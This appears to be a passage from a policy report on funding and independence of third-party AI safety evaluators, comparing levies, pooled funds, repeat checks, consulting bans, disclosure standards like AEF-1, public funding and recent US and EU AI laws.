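| Compulsory levy | The firm can't withhold payment | The industry can lobby over the levy | Mostly reasoning |
| Pooled fund with assigned inspectors | The firm can't dismiss or shop for an inspector | Firms can try to influence the fund's administrator | A randomised trial that also changed other things |
| Repeat checks | Inspectors can't count on a false report going unnoticed | Both inspectors may miss the same thing | The same trial, and weaker evidence from outside it |
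| Ban on other business | The firm can't offer consulting work | The firm can still end the inspection contract | Mixed |
| Disclosure | None directly, though readers can allow for bias | Nearly all of it | Weak |
| Public funding | The industry doesn't pay the overseer | Politicians control the budget | No clean comparison |

### Compulsory levies

Listed companies and broker-dealers must pay an accounting support fee to the PCAOB, the board that inspects American audit firms, or face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's finances, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Because the fee comes from the audit firms' clients, a firm cannot respond to a harsh inspection by withholding it.

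*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards.

Companies still pay their auditors directly, though, rather than through the PCAOB's levy. The levy shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but not whether auditors would become stricter if the levy paid for audits too.

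A levy is also less reliable when there are few payers. If five AI developers split a $50 million cost equally, each pays $10 million. If one refuses, the overseer loses a fifth of its income until a court intervenes or the other four pay $12.5 million each. The PCAOB, by contrast, can collect from thousands of companies. Kalkar and colleagues propose advance payments and a reserve, which should prevent a sudden shortage.

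The drug industry's user fees, which are also cited as a model, expire every five years, and the industry negotiates their renewal. Copying them exactly would therefore be a mistake. A permanent levy that recovers a fixed total, like the one that funds nuclear inspections, would give developers fewer chances to bargain.

### Pooled funds with assigned inspectors

A pooled fund collects money from many firms and has a separate administrator pay the inspectors. Kalkar and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI. It would work roughly as follows:

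1. A legislature requires AI companies to pay into the fund, with higher charges for more complex evaluations.
2. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and for what kinds of work.
3. The fund's administrator invites bids. Each IVO submits a plan naming the system, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first checks competence, security and conflicts of interest, and then compares costs. If several bidders qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
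5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages, whatever it finds.

The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more faults, so it wouldn't have the incentive of an agency funded by fines, which gains from doubtful violations. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't easily reward an IVO for pleasing the industry.

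The proposal also deals with access to information, which a change in payment alone would not secure. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator could order it to. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by hiding the facts.

Developers would have reason to influence the administrator instead of the evaluators. Under client-pays, a developer has to win over one evaluator at a time, whereas a friendly administrator could assign lenient evaluators to every developer. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and IVOs out of the administrator's governance and have an independent auditor check the fund each year. But they would let companies give technical advice on the invitations to bid, and a company could use that advice to narrow the question the evaluation has to answer. Politicians might also appoint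 a friend as administrator.

Speed is another difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading lab's model releases. If bidding takes six weeks and the evaluation takes 20 working days, the report will arrive after ten weeks, and the company may already have released its next model. The administrator could save time by assigning evaluators a year ahead, before anyone knows which models they will test.

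A lottery or rotation also needs enough competent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train newcomers, but training takes time. The designation body, the administrator and several other institutions in their plan don't yet exist for AI. The four authors also work in or near the evaluation business, which would gain from a compulsory fund.

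Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can make a firm pay for a review without letting it choose the reviewer, and it doesn't need a fund to do this. The reviewer is an independent expert called a skilled person. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. The firm can't shop for a lenient reviewer if the FCA makes the appointment, but it may be able to if it makes the appointment itself, depending on how closely the FCA supervises its choice.

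Comparing reviews under the two kinds of appointment would help test whether who chooses the reviewer matters more than who pays. But the FCA probably doesn't decide at random when to appoint the reviewer itself, so the firms in the two groups may differ. A skilled-person review also starts only when the regulator asks for one, so it suits suspected problems better than routine testing.

Companies can set up a funding pool without a law, but its future then depends on them. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take the money back, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the board spends about $22 million a year, so the original sum runs out and the board needs more money from Meta. The arrangement protects members well from punishment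 for a single decision, but less well if Meta loses interest in the project.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund that would begin with money raised through an association of AI developers. This could start sooner than a statutory levy, but a developer that disliked the results could leave unless it had committed its money for several years.

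### Checking the work again

In Gujarat, assigned auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Repeat checks increase the chance that a false report will harm the auditor who wrote it, and they can do so even if the client still pays the auditor.

The earlier example of an auditor who weighs a lost client against a penalty shows how much checking this might take. The auditor would lose 60 by reporting honestly and 500 if penalised for a false report, so lying was the worse choice once the chance of a penalty passed 12 percent. If a public body repeats one evaluation in ten and recognises a softened finding half the time, the chance is only 5 percent. It would have to repeat about one in four to pass 12 percent. If the client couldn't dismiss the evaluator, much less checking would be enough to deter a knowingly false report.

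Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body examine a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that prompted credible complaints. An IVO that drew unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

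Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because two teams may miss the same problem. Forensic laboratories offer a partial solution by giving staff samples with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing similar test cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which ones are tests. For AI, a test case might be a model with a planted fault. This would check whether evaluators find known kinds of fault and report them honestly, but not whether they would notice a kind of danger that nobody had thought of.

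Checks also cost money, which may be why Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors without them. A legislature could make the same choice for AI, since a new appointment system is easier to present as an achievement than a budget for repeat evaluations.

### Bans on other business

A ban on consulting stops a company from offering an evaluator a larger contract in return for a favourable report. Kalkar and colleagues propose applying the logic of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to IVOs by barring them from selling advice, or help with fixing problems, to the companies they evaluate. Without that rule, an evaluator could find a fault and then offer to repair it, which might make it too harsh about faults it knows how to fix and too lenient about the rest.

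The September 2026 open letter from AI researchers took a similar position, though it allowed evaluators to be paid for the evaluations themselves. It seems to have had more than 200 signatories by early October, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Such a rule would apply to Accenture but not to an evaluator whose whole income came from evaluating Anthropic, although that evaluator might be more afraid than Accenture of losing the contract.

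The studies of financial auditors reached different conclusions about whether consulting fees weakened audits, so the evidence for a ban is mixed. In AI, the ban could also reduce the number of evaluators. A small organisation may need other contracts to survive between evaluations, and if it can't sell safety tools to developers, it may depend more on evaluation fees. A pooled fund that provided steady work would make the ban easier for small organisations to manage.

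A company can also tempt an evaluator with a job instead of a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. That would reduce the temptation but also keep experienced people out of a very small profession.

### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Disclosure tells readers about the funding without changing it. The main standard for AI evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

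Besides addressing conflicts of interest, AEF-1 asks that evaluators be able to put open-ended queries to the system and ideally examine its inner workings, according to Adan and colleagues. Evaluators should also have enough time and computing power, and control over their methods and how they present the results. The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". People who hold shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it. Evaluators disclose their other ties, partly through a checklist.

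Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. Its ban on controlling the evaluator applies only to the company that makes the system. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking this rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. The question about employment covers only current jobs, so it can miss past consulting. One researcher had advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI listed the researcher as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

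Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard does not require anyone to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 overlooks decades of experience with conflicts of interest in other fields.

The Forum could easily close several of these gaps by asking about the previous four years, job talks, competitors and donors' shareholdings. A form would be much less useful for future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises. Almost every evaluator hopes the company will invite it back, so almost all would tick that box and readers would learn little.

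People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1. The criticism of AEF-1 appeared on 3 December 2026, and the Forum doesn't seem to have replied publicly yet.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it helped readers learn about the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. But readers still can't tell whether those talks changed the report. Moore and colleagues warned that disclosure can even make advice more biased. Disclosure works best as a way to enforce other rules, since an administrator can't exclude an evaluator for a conflict that nobody has reported.

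### Public money

Funding evaluators through taxes removes the industry's direct control over their budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes it much larger than the leading nonprofits. But a government that wants to attract AI companies can cut that budget or tell the institute to be cautious. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, in some circumstances, it may be wise to shield the designation body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

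Even modest oversight costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early plan to enrol AI auditors and take complaints about them, which would not have covered any evaluations.

Public money doesn't guarantee that an institute controls its own work either. Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks for an international test of AI agents in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models. Singapore and Britain led the testing. An institute like this can take no money from AI companies and still need another government's help to repeat a result.

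The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm from air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Carmakers might prefer the institute to find less harm and the regulator might prefer it to find more, so each has a reason to object if the other interferes.

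Joint funding is vulnerable because either sponsor can leave. It also suits research on shared questions better than verdicts on particular firms. A study of exhaust fumes affects all carmakers, whereas an evaluation of one AI model may seriously harm a single developer. A similar institute could usefully test whether evaluation methods work, since every evaluator needs to know this and no developer has much reason to fund the research alone.

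### Could insurers choose the evaluators?

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own verifiers. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so insurers should want accurate evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes insurers as natural clients for auditors, but there is so little evidence comparing payment models that it does not recommend one.

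Insurance would work best for losses that an insurer can pay. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 percent of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. Developers would also look for the cheapest policy, which might come from the insurer that asked the fewest questions. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, so they may not want the job.

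### What the new AI laws require

| Law | Must the developer have an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No particular body |
| California SB 813 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
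| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. Its law requires the developer to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

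That last rule presumably refers to ties such as shareholdings, because the developer has to hire an auditor, and an ordinary audit fee is also a financial tie. The state's interpretation of "financial interest" would determine whether the rule disqualifies an auditor that earns money by helping customers use the developer's products. Developers must also pay fees to the state, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois could in theory use such a fee to pay auditors it assigns, but the law doesn't set up that system.

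California's SB 813 explicitly allows an IVO to "accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. To be designated, an IVO should also have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed".

Like OpenAI's similar rule, the ban on payment by result doesn't protect an evaluator from losing next year's contract. The phrase about operational dependence could matter more, because it might describe METR's position at Anthropic. California could exclude the evaluators with the best access if it reads the phrase broadly, but evaluators will still fear losing access if it reads the phrase narrowly.

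SB 813 also gives the job of identifying standards to groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The engineers will know things that officials don't, but they could steer the standards towards tests that their employers expect to pass.

SB 813 does not require developers to use an IVO, and a good report brings only a limited legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have led courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that presumption, which made a favourable report less valuable and gives developers less reason to shop for one.

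California's other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, which can make misconduct easier to trace but doesn't change who pays them. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection backed amendments to tighten the bill's limits on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, has said evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

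A Connecticut pilot will let the state select up to five IVOs. Companies can volunteer for assessment, and those that pass may use the result to support their case in civil suits. With so few IVOs, the state can watch each one closely. But a company that chooses among them could still look for the most lenient one, and it would have a reason to, since passing may help it in court.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine compulsory assessments with federal licences for evaluators. A licence protects the public only if the licensing body is willing to withdraw it. Licensed rating agencies still favoured their clients, as did certified auditors in Gujarat, so who assigns the evaluator would still matter.

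A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That could encourage evaluators to enter the field and speak frankly about risks. It would also remove most of the threat of lawsuits, which gives financial auditors one of their main reasons to be careful.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluation if they can find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the shortage of evaluators may limit this duty, and lists Meta and the Chinese developers among the companies that had not signed by January 2026. A signatory that looks for its own evaluator can shop for a lenient one, just as a developer in Illinois can.

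The European Commission's own powers are a stronger safeguard because it can demand access without the company's invitation. The EU's AI Act lets it use "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, commented on a draft of more detailed rules and welcomed wording that would extend this to the model's internal parameters, the systems that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. An evaluator working under those powers could publish a harsh finding and still have access the following year.
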